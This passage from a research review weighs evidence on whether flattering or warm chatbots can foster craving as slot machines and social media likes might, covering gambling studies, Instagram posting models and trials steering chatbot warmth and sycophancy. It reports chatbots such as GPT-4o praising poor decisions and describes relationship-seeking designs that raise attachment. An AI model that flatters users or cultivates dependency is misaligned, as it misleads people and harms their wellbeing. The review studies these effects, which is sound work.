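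Zack and colleagues removed the lever to see whether uncertainty would matter if the rats didn't have to do anything. In 15 sessions of about 40 minutes, a light came on and sugar water followed 25%, 50% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Another group got the sugar water without the light. In this and two similar experiments, the 50% group was the most active after amphetamine, but the differences were modest.

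Some details fit the theory poorly. At the first amphetamine test, the 50% group broke the light beams that tracked movement 2,205 times on average, compared with 2,025 for the group without the light, 1,909 for the 100% group and 1,296 for the 25% group. The 25% group should have come second if uncertainty were all that mattered, but it came last. With eight rats in each group, these differences could be due to chance. During training, the rats that always got sugar poked their noses into the dispenser most while the light was on, followed by the 50% group and then the 25% group.

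Even so, these experiments are the best evidence that uncertain rewards can change the dopamine system, because the researchers decided which animals got which reward schedule. Their main weakness as a guide to chatbots is that most used a drug to detect the change. Robinson and Berridge mention a more relevant finding, that exposure to uncertainty also made animals seek food more.

Zack and colleagues argue that a 50% reward schedule closely matches real gambling, since one commercial slot machine paid something on 45.8% of spins. But another slot machine, Lobstermania, pays something on only 5.1% to 32.6% of spins, depending on the number of lines played, so a 50% schedule doesn't match all slot machines.

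### Dopamine in people with gambling disorder

Zack and colleagues describe a similar test on people, in which Boileau and colleagues gave amphetamine to men with gambling disorder and to healthy men and measured their dopamine release with a PET scanner. The men with gambling disorder released more dopamine than the healthy men in the parts of the striatum associated with thought and movement.

In the limbic striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the two groups did not differ in dopamine release. This fits poorly with incentive-sensitization theory, because animal studies usually find sensitized release there. Among the gamblers, however, those with more severe symptoms released more dopamine in that region. Zack and colleagues suggest that the group difference elsewhere in the striatum may reflect habit, so the study could support either sensitization or habit as an explanation.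 People addicted to drugs, by contrast, typically release less dopamine than healthy people in such tests.

Linnet and colleagues scanned 18 people with gambling disorder and 16 healthy people during a gambling task. Among the gamblers, dopamine release was highest in those whose chances of making a good choice were close to 50%, a pattern not found in the healthy people. This fits the monkey experiment, but the study compared different people rather than changing the odds for each person. The study of expected winnings described earlier found no difference in how gamblers and healthy people responded to the outcome itself, so it doesn't confirm the weaker response to winning among gamblers that Linnet cites.

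Clark and colleagues estimate that gambling becomes a problem for only 1% to 5% of people, and here too, their brains may have been unusual before they started. Bode and colleagues report that rats that are strong sign-trackers choose high-risk, high-reward options more often, which suggests that a strong response to cues could lead people to gamble. To find out whether the brain differences or the gambling came first, researchers would have to scan people before they started gambling and follow them for years.

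### How chatbots compare with slot machines

In 2025, Shen and Yoon analyzed chatbot interfaces and identified several features that might encourage addiction: answers that vary unpredictably, empathy and agreement, notifications, and replies that appear immediately. Because they drew the list from the designs, the effects on users are hypotheses.

The two researchers and their colleagues later compared the list with 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots (Shen, Huang and colleagues, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, 2026). Agreeableness came up in 13 of the 37 companionship accounts that mentioned a design feature, but in only 4 of the 48 such roleplay accounts, where users more often mentioned customization and the limitless supply of content. A few people mentioned instant replies. The design features the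 researchers recorded did not include unpredictable answers or notifications, even though the earlier list had guided their analysis.

These users described an experience almost opposite to playing a slot machine. People can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. One user said that no other platform matched the variety of new responses, so unpredictability may play some role. People may also not notice what draws them back, so the posts can't rule out an effect of uncertainty.

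Approval that never fails is like the lever that always delivers a reward. If uncertainty increases sensitization, such approval should sensitize people less than approval that comes and goes. If a chatbot approves 95% of the time, the variance in approval is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which is about a fifth of the maximum, reached at 50%. Cocaine is addictive even though it works every time, but it raises dopamine directly, whereas approval might need uncertainty to have a similar effect.

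A less flattering chatbot's verdicts can be nearly as uncertain as a flattering one's. At the rates given earlier for Reddit disputes, a writer who couldn't guess the verdict would face an uncertainty of about 0.15 with Gemini (18% approval) and 0.17 with Qwen (79%). But people can often tell when they have behaved badly, which makes an honest chatbot's verdict easier to predict.

Uncertainty could also return in other ways, even if the chatbot approves of everything:

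- **Regenerated answers.** Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Suppose a user presses the regenerate button until he gets a reply he loves, and one reply in five is good enough. He needs five tries on average, but about one time in ten he needs more than ten. This is a variable-ratio schedule, though what varies may be the quality of the answer and not the approval.
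- **Varying warmth.** A chatbot may sound delighted one day and merely polite the next. A lasting change after a software update would matter less, because the user would soon learn to expect the new tone.
- **Unprompted messages.** The user can't predict when they will arrive and does nothing to earn them, which makes them more like Zack and colleagues' light than like a lever.
- **Locked content.** An app could hide a picture or message until the user pays to see it. He would then be spending money without knowing whether he would like what he got, which comes closest to gambling.

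No experiment seems to have varied any of these features and measured whether people want a chatbot more over time. The table separates what researchers have measured from what is only an analogy.

| Feature | Slot machine | Nearest equivalent in a chatbot | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain reward | Something back on 5% to 33% of Lobstermania spins | Approval in most answers that take a position | Rates measured for both; effect on craving approval is an analogy |
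| Speed | A spin every 3 to 6 seconds | Fast replies, but the user must read them and write back | Measured for slot machines; otherwise an analogy |
| Near miss | A symbol stops one place away | An answer that is almost right | Effect measured for slot machines; otherwise an analogy |
| Disguised loss | Winning sounds after a net loss | Praise for a poor decision | Arousal measured for slot machines and approval rates for chatbots; effect on wanting is an analogy |
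| Cues | Lights, chimes and spinning reels | Notifications and the first words of a reply | Analogy |
| Money at stake | Every spin | Often none, or a fixed fee | Clear difference |
| Chasing losses | Characteristic of problem gambling | No close equivalent | Clear difference |

The comparison with near misses in gambling is weak. Clark and colleagues argue that gamblers keep playing after near misses because they mistake chance for skill. A chatbot user has some control, since rewording a request can often improve an almost perfect answer, so trying again makes sense, as it does in target practice.

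Praise for a poor decision, such as GPT-4o's praise for the person who left garbage in a park, is more like a disguised loss. It may be even harder to detect than a disguised loss on a slot machine, which displays the player's balance after every spin. A user may not find out for weeks that the message his chatbot praised has upset his sister.

Money is the largest difference between gambling and chatbots. A gambler who has lost $300 has a reason to keep playing apart from pleasure or cues, because a big win could recover the money, and each further loss gives her more to win back. A chatbot subscriber usually pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, so sending more doesn't add to his losses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) lists financial harm among the possible risks of chatbots. Apps that charge for each message or picture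 would be closer to gambling, but a user who overspent on one still couldn't win the money back by sending another message.

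## Social media and repeated exposure to likes

People don't bet money to get likes on social media and have no losses to win back, so in that respect likes resemble a chatbot's approval more closely than a slot machine's payouts do. Billions of people use social media, many for years. If frequent approval sensitizes people, some of these users should show signs of sensitization.

Likes come from people, and their number varies from post to post. People value approval less when they think a machine wrote it, and uncertainty may make people want a reward more, so likes could be a stronger reward than a chatbot's approval. But a chatbot can approve of someone dozens of times in an evening, while most people post much less often.

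### What models of posting estimate

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They examined whether likes affect how long people wait before posting again, treating a post like a rat's lever press and the likes that followed like food.

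The model balances two costs. Posting again soon takes effort, because the user has to take and upload another picture. Waiting means missing likes he could have been getting, and this cost is higher when likes come in quickly. A simple way to write the balance is:

*cost of waiting τ days = C / τ + R × τ*

Here C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate of reward. The cost is lowest when:

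*τ = √(C / R)*

Suppose C is 16 and a user gets 4 likes a day. The user's best gap between posts is 2 days. If the user starts getting 6 likes a day, the best gap falls to about 1.6 days, which is 18% shorter. If the likes drop back to 4 a day, the best gap returns to 2 days.

A real user has to learn R from experience, so in the model each prediction error changes both the user's estimate of R and their posting speed. The researchers estimated each person's learning rate, effort cost and initial posting speed.

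For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no effect. Gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter.

These figures don't prove that likes caused the faster posting, because someone on a spectacular vacation may post more often and also get more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. So likes can affect how soon people post, at least within a single session.

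Learning from likes is different from sensitization. In the example, the user posts faster because he gets more likes, while each like keeps the same value. If he were sensitized, he would respond more and more strongly to the same number of likes. If κ, the factor that multiplies a reward's pull, rose from 1 to 1.5 while he still got 4 likes a day, he would act as if he were getting 6, and the gap between his posts would shrink to the same 1.6 days.

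Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether people whose likes had stayed level for months posted more and more often. Lindström and colleagues didn't do this, and they say their data don't directly show whether heavy use is addictive. They did find that people with more Instagram followers got less value from each additional like, which they suggest could be habituation. But these people may also care less about one more like because they already get so many, much as a rich person cares less about another dollar.

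### Whether young people are more sensitive to likes

Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied the same model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but rates varied so much within each group that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time.

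The estimates for individuals were also unreliable. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and fitted the model to their posts, the correlation between the estimated and true rates was only 0.18. The model could still detect a difference between large groups, but it would be poor at identifying a teenager who was unusually sensitive to likes.

A high learning rate isn't a sign of addiction either. As Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out about the adolescents they studied, it makes people post sooner when likes increase but also lose interest sooner when likes stop. A person with a sensitized desire for likes should be slow to lose interest.

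In a second study, 92 adolescents aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults aged 30 to 40 posted memes for 14 minutes. Each post got 28 to 34 likes in the first half and 6 to 18 in the second. When the likes decreased, the adolescents' mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and the adults' by about 3. But the two groups didn't differ in how the change in likes affected their posting speed.

Prediction-error learning predicts this drop in mood when expected approval doesn't arrive. It could also be a contrast effect, since 12 likes may seem disappointing after 30. Everyone got the half with more likes first, so boredom may have contributed too. A group that got few likes from the start would have helped separate these explanations.

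### Surveys that separate wanting from liking

Researchers use the posting models to infer what people value from their behavior, but they can measure wanting and liking separately with surveys. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, surveyed 411 people aged 18 to 30 who spent an average of 4.6 hours a day on social media. Four questions measured liking, such as whether social media gave them pleasure, and four measured wanting, such as whether seeing their phone gave them a strong desire to check it.

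The table shows how strongly each predicted people's use after the researchers accounted for the other. A value of 0.39 means that people one standard deviation higher in wanting checked 0.39 standard deviations more often.

| Outcome | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on social media | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| How often people checked | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Symptoms of problematic use | 0.38 | 0.09 |

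Liking predicted time spent slightly better than wanting did, but wanting was a much better predictor of frequent checking and problematic use. This roughly fits incentive-sensitization theory, since the urge to open an app comes before any enjoyment of it.

Wadsley and Ihssen also showed participants social media app logos with a red notification badge and asked how much each made them want to check the app. Cue reactivity, this response minus the response to other apps' logos, correlated with wanting (r = 0.21) but not significantly with liking (r = 0.07).

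The first correlation is weak because the two measures share only about 4% of their variation. It may also be partly due to overlap between the questions. One of the wanting questions is about the desire to check social media on seeing a phone, which is itself a cue. Similarly, the scale for problematic use covers preoccupation and withdrawal, so people who report strong urges on one questionnaire are likely to score high on the other.

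Cue reactivity correlated with frequent checking but not significantly with problematic use. In an earlier study by the same researchers, it had correlated with both, but that study had no comparison logos, so the correlations may reflect that some people respond more strongly to any app icon.

A reaction-time task came closer to measuring attraction that people don't consciously feel. Participants pressed keys to move toward or away from logos on a screen. They took an average of 666 milliseconds to move toward social media logos, compared with 784 for logos such as Maps and Weather. But the size of this bias explained less than 2% of the variation in how much participants checked social media, and it didn't predict problematic use. Social media logos seem to attract most young users, which ordinary learning could explain.

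One task measured desire for approval itself by having participants choose between £1 and twice as many likes on their next post. The money offered rose to as much as £100 for those who kept choosing likes. People who gave up more money for likes checked social media slightly more often (r = 0.14), but they didn't report more problematic use (r = 0.03). Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, found a closer connection when they asked the same 411 people why they used social media. Social rewards, including making a good impression and comparing oneself with others, were the motives most closely linked to problematic use, so wanting approval may be different from wanting more likes.

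In *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) looked for the same separation across four kinds of substance and ten behaviors, including gambling, shopping and social media. They asked 749 adults in Hungary about the substances or behaviors each person reported overdoing. Participants imagined themselves just before, during and after each one. At each point, they rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop.

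Heavier users needed more willpower before, during and especially after the activity. Their liking was slightly lower before and during it, but intensity of use explained very little of the difference. File and colleagues conclude that wanting increases with use while liking hardly changes.

Willpower is a sensible measure in some cases. A recovering drinker may say that she doesn't want a drink and still struggle to refuse one. But willpower also depends on how hard a thing is to avoid. Someone who checks social media every half hour has to resist it dozens of times a day, even if each urge is mild. The willpower question asked afterward covered the next 24 hours, while the other two gave no period, which may be why the increase was largest for willpower. A strong habit would also take willpower to break.

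The results also combine all 14 substances and behaviors, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for social media on its own. Wanting rose with intensity for behaviors as well as for substances, but the behaviors included gambling, overeating and work.

A more serious problem is that both surveys measured each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone's wanting grew. File and colleagues found that impulsive people reported more wanting, so an existing trait could explain some of the pattern. They didn't ask how long people had engaged in each behavior, which would have been a first step toward testing whether wanting grows.

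### Frequent checking and the adolescent brain

Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media*, recruited 169 sixth- and seventh-grade students from three public middle schools in rural North Carolina and scanned their brains repeatedly over three years. The students reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. In the scanner, they waited for social feedback, which could be rewarding or punishing.

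At age 12, students who habitually checked social media had weaker brain responses than other students while waiting for social feedback. Over the next three years, their responses increased, while those of students who checked less often decreased. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Social media usage and response to social feedback*, the brain regions involved included the ventral striatum, amygdala and insula.

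This is the closest that social media research comes to showing a growing response to approval. The feedback participants received in the scanner was also more general than likes on a particular app, so if checking social media caused the change, its effects may have spread to other kinds of approval. That broader craving would matter most for chatbot users.

The study can't show that checking was the cause, because Maza and colleagues didn't assign students to check more or less often, and the two groups already differed at 12. Frequent checkers might have had more active social lives, gone through puberty at a different time or cared more about their classmates' opinions. One alternative explanation, that a strong response to approval led students to check more, fits poorly because the habitual checkers started with the weaker response. That fits the deficiency theory better, according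 to which people with an underactive reward system seek out more reward.

A growing response to feedback may not reflect growing desire either, because the task included social punishment, and the amygdala and insula respond to unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones. The students could have become more anxious about what others thought of them. The Winston Center's *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive*, a summary from the researchers' university, adds that greater sensitivity could lead to compulsive checking or help teenagers handle a social life that is increasingly online. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a 2026 review, notes that other studies of screen use found no effect on how the brain's functions are organized.

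### What happens when people stop

If opponent-process theory applies to likes as it does to addictive drugs, people who stop using social media should feel worse and want it more. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) asked 51 students to give up social media for a week. The students used their phones to rate their mood and cravings three times a day, from three days before the break until four days after it. A third of them scored high enough on a questionnaire to count as disordered users.

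The students' cravings didn't change significantly after the week's break, and neither did their response to app logos or their tendency to move toward the logos in the reaction-time task. The researchers also had the students press a key repeatedly to earn 10 or 30 seconds on social media. The students worked slightly less hard for it after the break than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

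The students' moods showed no clear sign of withdrawal. Negative feelings and boredom fell slightly during the break. Positive feelings were lowest after the students went back to social media, averaging 41 out of 100 compared with 45 during the break and 48 before it. If stopping had caused the drop, positive feelings should have recovered once the students started again. Those with more symptoms of problematic use didn't have a harder week than the others.

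Only 7 of the 51 students stayed off social media completely. The rest cut down, and average use fell from 208 minutes a day to 35. They may have used it just enough to keep cravings away, as a smoker might by having three cigarettes instead of twenty. The study also had no comparison group, and only 35 students answered enough of the phone surveys for the researchers to analyze their moods. The results suggest that severe withdrawal from social media is unlikely in ordinary users, but they can't rule out mild withdrawal in general or severe withdrawal in a small minority.

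Other trials have produced mixed results. Wadsley and Ihssen cite one in which a week without social media increased cravings and boredom, and another in which it reduced stress, especially in heavier users. In a trial that assigned people to stay off social media for one to four weeks or use it as usual, the break had no effect on well-being or loneliness. A systematic review of "digital detox" studies found that some reported benefits, some harms and some no effect. Another review, covering several possible behavioral addictions, found that increased craving was the most commonly reported effect of short breaks.

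Some trials of giving up social media leave out the people most relevant to the study of craving. Brown and Kuss (2020), in *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness*, reported that 61 people felt better and more connected after a week off social media. But they excluded 13 others who failed to stay off it and who may have had the strongest cravings. They also had no comparison group, so participants may have felt better because they expected to.

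Most of these trials lasted a week or two, which is too short to show whether wanting persists through a month without the reward. Brown and Kuss describe a study in which people gave up Facebook for 99 days. Among those who stayed away throughout, the compulsion to check it was strongest at the beginning and then faded, whereas sensitized wanting should have persisted. However, people with lasting cravings may have returned to Facebook early and so been excluded from that result.

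After the break in Wadsley and Ihssen's study, the students used social media for 146 minutes a day, well below the original 208. Wadsley and Ihssen also cite a large trial in which people who had deactivated Facebook for four weeks still used it less several weeks later. Neither result suggests that a break makes most people want social media more.

### Habit, self-control and the word "addiction"

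A habit could explain why people check social media constantly without enjoying it much or missing it badly. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested this idea on nearly 685,000 Twitter posts by 2,696 people. They combined reward learning with a habit, which they defined as a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the likes. In simplified form:

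*next gap = w × gap from habit + (1 − w) × gap from reward learning*

Here w is the weight of habit. Suppose a user has recently posted every 2 days, but a popular post would lead a pure reward learner to post again after 1 day. If w is 0.7, the expected gap is 1.7 days, so the likes shorten it only slightly.

This combined model explained the posts better than habit or reward learning alone, and better than the model Lindström and colleagues used. Frequent posters gave slightly more weight to habit and kept a steadier pace, but they didn't learn faster from likes overall. If a growing desire for likes were driving the most frequent posters, one might expect them to respond more strongly to likes than other people do.

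The evidence for habit has limits too. A person might post steadily because of her job or because she shares an article every morning, and the model would count either as habit. Turner and colleagues studied posting, while people worry mostly about checking and scrolling on social media. They found no relationship between people's well-being and either how habitual their posting was or how quickly they learned from likes.

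The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested habit formation with a randomized experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some people to use social media less for a limited time, and these people still used it less after the payments ended. Letting some people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially. People who want such limits presumably expect to use social media more than they think they should. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

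That estimate concerns how much people use social media, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users have a problem. Economists also use "habit formation" more broadly, for any case in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, so the term could cover sensitized wanting as well as an automatic routine. But the effect of the payments shows that demand can fall when people cut down, which fits an ordinary habit better than a craving that outlasts months of abstinence.

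Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most people who think they are addicted to social media have a habit instead. According to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, they surveyed 1,204 American adults in research published in 2025. Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports that 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only about 2% had symptoms suggesting possible addiction, including cravings, loss of control and withdrawal. Wadsley and Ihssen found a similar gap in their 2022 survey, in which 30% of participants believed they were addicted and 6% met the questionnaire's threshold.

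Anderson and Wood's findings suggest that calling frequent social media use an addiction leads people to overestimate how addicted they are and may worsen how they see their own use, according to Nature Asia (2025). The pair counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit." Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that, for habitual users, the researchers recommend removing triggers and reducing notifications instead of relying on willpower.

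Ahene puts Instagram's American users at 121 million, so even two percent would be about 2.4 million people. Incentive-sensitization theory predicts that only a vulnerable minority will be affected, so Anderson and Wood's result is compatible with it. But the questionnaires used to find that minority can give misleading results. Wadsley and Ihssen cite a study that adapted the usual criteria for social media addiction to time spent with friends, and 69% of people qualified as addicted to their friends.

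### Which predictions social media supports

Prediction-error learning has the best support of the accounts in the earlier table of predictions. Experiments have confirmed that people post sooner when likes increase and feel worse when expected likes don't arrive. Habit has the next best support. It explains why the most frequent posters don't respond more to likes than others do, and why people who cut down often keep using social media less afterward.

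The opponent-process account fits the evidence poorly, because most people who stop using social media don't feel worse and then recover when they return. Testing Koob's version, in which the baseline for all rewards falls, would require much longer studies of the heaviest users. The only evidence for habituation to likes is that people with many followers respond to them less strongly. None of these studies tested reassurance-seeking, and none could distinguish contrast from disappointment.

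Research on social media supports part of what incentive sensitization predicts. Wanting correlates with frequent checking more strongly than liking does, and app logos attract people even after a week of greatly reduced use. Theories of learning and habit also predict much of this. Incentive sensitization differs in predicting that wanting keeps rising in the same person after learning has leveled off, but no study here measured wanting repeatedly for long enough to test this. Maza and colleagues found a brain response that grew over three years, but they can't tell whether the students came to want approval more or to fear disapproval more.

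## Trials that expose people to warm or flattering chatbots for weeks

Most research on social media observes people who have been collecting likes for years. With chatbots, researchers can study people closer to when they start using them. They can randomly assign people to talk to a warmer or colder chatbot for weeks and repeatedly ask them the same questions. Several teams have done this since 2025. Their trials are the most direct evidence on whether people come to want a chatbot more than they like it, but only one varied flattery itself.

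### One chatbot at five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that acts like a friend. It jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and presents itself as invested in the user. Flattery often accompanies this behavior but isn't part of the definition.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. Using thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal answers, the researchers found one list of numbers, the vector, that makes friendly answers more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. They could then choose the dose:

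*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was most like a friend. They steered the model because users can talk a chatbot out of a simple instruction to be friendly. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

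In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions within each study, but not to the studies themselves, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are weaker than comparisons between versions.

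### Liking faded while attachment grew

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings didn't differ between the two groups and stayed stable.

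Kirk and colleagues attribute the change to two trends of about equal size. People habituated to the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Between the first and twentieth sessions, that adds up to a fall of about 3.2 points and a rise of about 3.6.

Prediction-error learning could explain both. If people expect a chatbot to be moderately friendly, a very friendly one would pleasantly surprise them and a cold one would disappoint them. Both reactions would shrink as people learned what to expect.

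Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, or sadness that the week's conversations were over. This distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, plus 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. From the first Friday to the fourth, it rose by about 7 points with the relationship-seeking versions and 4 with the relationship-avoiding ones, so more than half of the rise occurred even with a relationship-avoiding chatbot.

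At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. Discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised this intention by 7.5 points. In the second study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on the same intention a month later.

The researchers also tested for attachment by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned nothing extra, or leave at once. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness. The relationship-seeking versions therefore didn't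 get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot than to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit shrank over the month and wellbeing did not improve. The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most results.

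### Whether people wanted the chatbot more

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that wanting separated from liking. The trial does show that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment, because the researchers assigned that manner at random. Whether the attachment is wanting depends mainly on what separation distress measures.

Sadness after the conversations end is an indirect measure of wanting, because incentive salience pulls a person toward a reward before it arrives. A bad feeling that grows with repetition and appears when a pleasure stops is closer to the b-process in Solomon and Corbit's theory. The sadness could also be ordinary fondness, like what people feel on the last day of a vacation.

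The researchers asked one question that came closer to measuring wanting, about whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions. They combined the answers with those to a question about acting on the chatbot's advice, and called the result reliance. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's friendliness did. Emotional topics raised it by 8.6 points on average, compared with 2.7 points for the relationship-seeking versions. The effect of emotional topics also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

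Another problem is that distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. On the first three Fridays they were finished with it only until Monday, but on the fourth they were finished for good. Sensitization or a growing counter-reaction should have raised distress in the second and third weeks too. The fourth Friday was also the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. The study's ending can't explain why distress rose more with the relationship-seeking versions, since it ended for everyone, but the extra rise was less than 3 points out of 100.

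### What the 23% figure means

An average can hide people who react strongly, so the researchers also estimated each person's trend in liking and in separation distress. They then sorted people into four profiles:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% |

The 23% is easy to misread as the share of people whom friendly chatbots made dependent. But it includes people who used every version, even the coldest. To estimate the effect of the chatbot's manner, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must have an exposure for one more of them to be affected:

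*number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)*

The researchers estimated that one more person would fit the dependency profile for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding version fit the profile, compared with 25% of those with a relationship-seeking one. Most people who fit the profile would probably have fit it with either version.

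The effect was larger when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The number needed to harm was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points. That comparison is closer to how people use companion apps, but it combines the effects of the chatbot's manner and the topic.

The profile depends only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell and whose distress rose by one point each counts the same as someone whose scores moved by 30 points. The statistical model also pulls each person's estimated trend toward the average, and because distress rose on average, someone whose distress barely changed could be counted as having rising distress.

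The percentages also suggest that liking and distress tended to move together. Liking fell in about 41% of people and distress rose in about 68%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both, the combination that suggests wanting without liking, but only 23% did.

The evidence for an effect of the chatbot's manner is also borderline. The researchers got a p-value of 0.025 with a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in the profile. A two-sided test, which also checks for a decrease, would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A one-sided test is legitimate when researchers have predicted the direction, as they had here, but a result this close to the threshold needs replication.

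Even a clear result would not show dependence as most people understand it, because nobody tested whether participants had difficulty doing without the chatbot. Only the people who had a single conversation answered a survey after a month away, so the trial can't show whether attachment lasted in those who had talked to the chatbot for four weeks. The researchers also paid participants to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they couldn't show stronger wanting by opening it more often.

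The growth in people's intention to seek AI companionship has a simpler explanation too. Someone who had never talked to a friendly chatbot might learn that it was pleasant and become more willing to do it again. The researchers measured this intention only before and after the month, so they can't tell whether it rose quickly and leveled off, as learning predicts, or kept rising, as sensitization predicts.

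The trial also can't isolate the effect of flattery. On a test of sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 36.9% with λ at −1.5 to 88.6% with λ at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, so the difference in sycophancy between its versions was probably smaller. People with a relationship-seeking version likely got more agreement along with the jokes and personal stories, and any of these could have made them more attached.

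### Why the friendliest version was not the most effective

Engagingness, attachment, the intention to seek AI companionship and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool all peaked when the dose, λ, was 0.5 and were lower when it was 1. Kirk and colleagues point out that in addiction, by contrast, larger doses usually produce more dependence. They suggest that a chatbot that is too emotional, or that claims to have lived a human life, may make people uneasy, as an almost human robot face does.

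People became most attached to the version they liked best, as one would expect if attachment follows liking. But this compares versions with one another, so liking and attachment could still diverge over time.

Commercial models have been moving toward this moderate dose. The researchers collected answers to 100 prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how relationship-seeking it was. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at a λ of 0.28, just over halfway from the unsteered version to the most effective dose in the trial.

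In a separate test, one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar scale. If the trend had continued at the same rate, the median model would have reached a λ of 0.5 in about seven months. This projection is rough because the analysis stops in 2025 and developers have since changed their models. The ratings also covered only single replies, and a chatbot may behave differently over a long conversation.

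### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that varied flattery while keeping the chatbot's tone the same. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to validate people even when not instructed to, so the researchers removed validating phrases from the neutral version's replies in a second step.

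Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval in their experiments, so any difference could have come from people avoiding criticism. Comparing flattery with the neutral version rules out that explanation.

Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 personal topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

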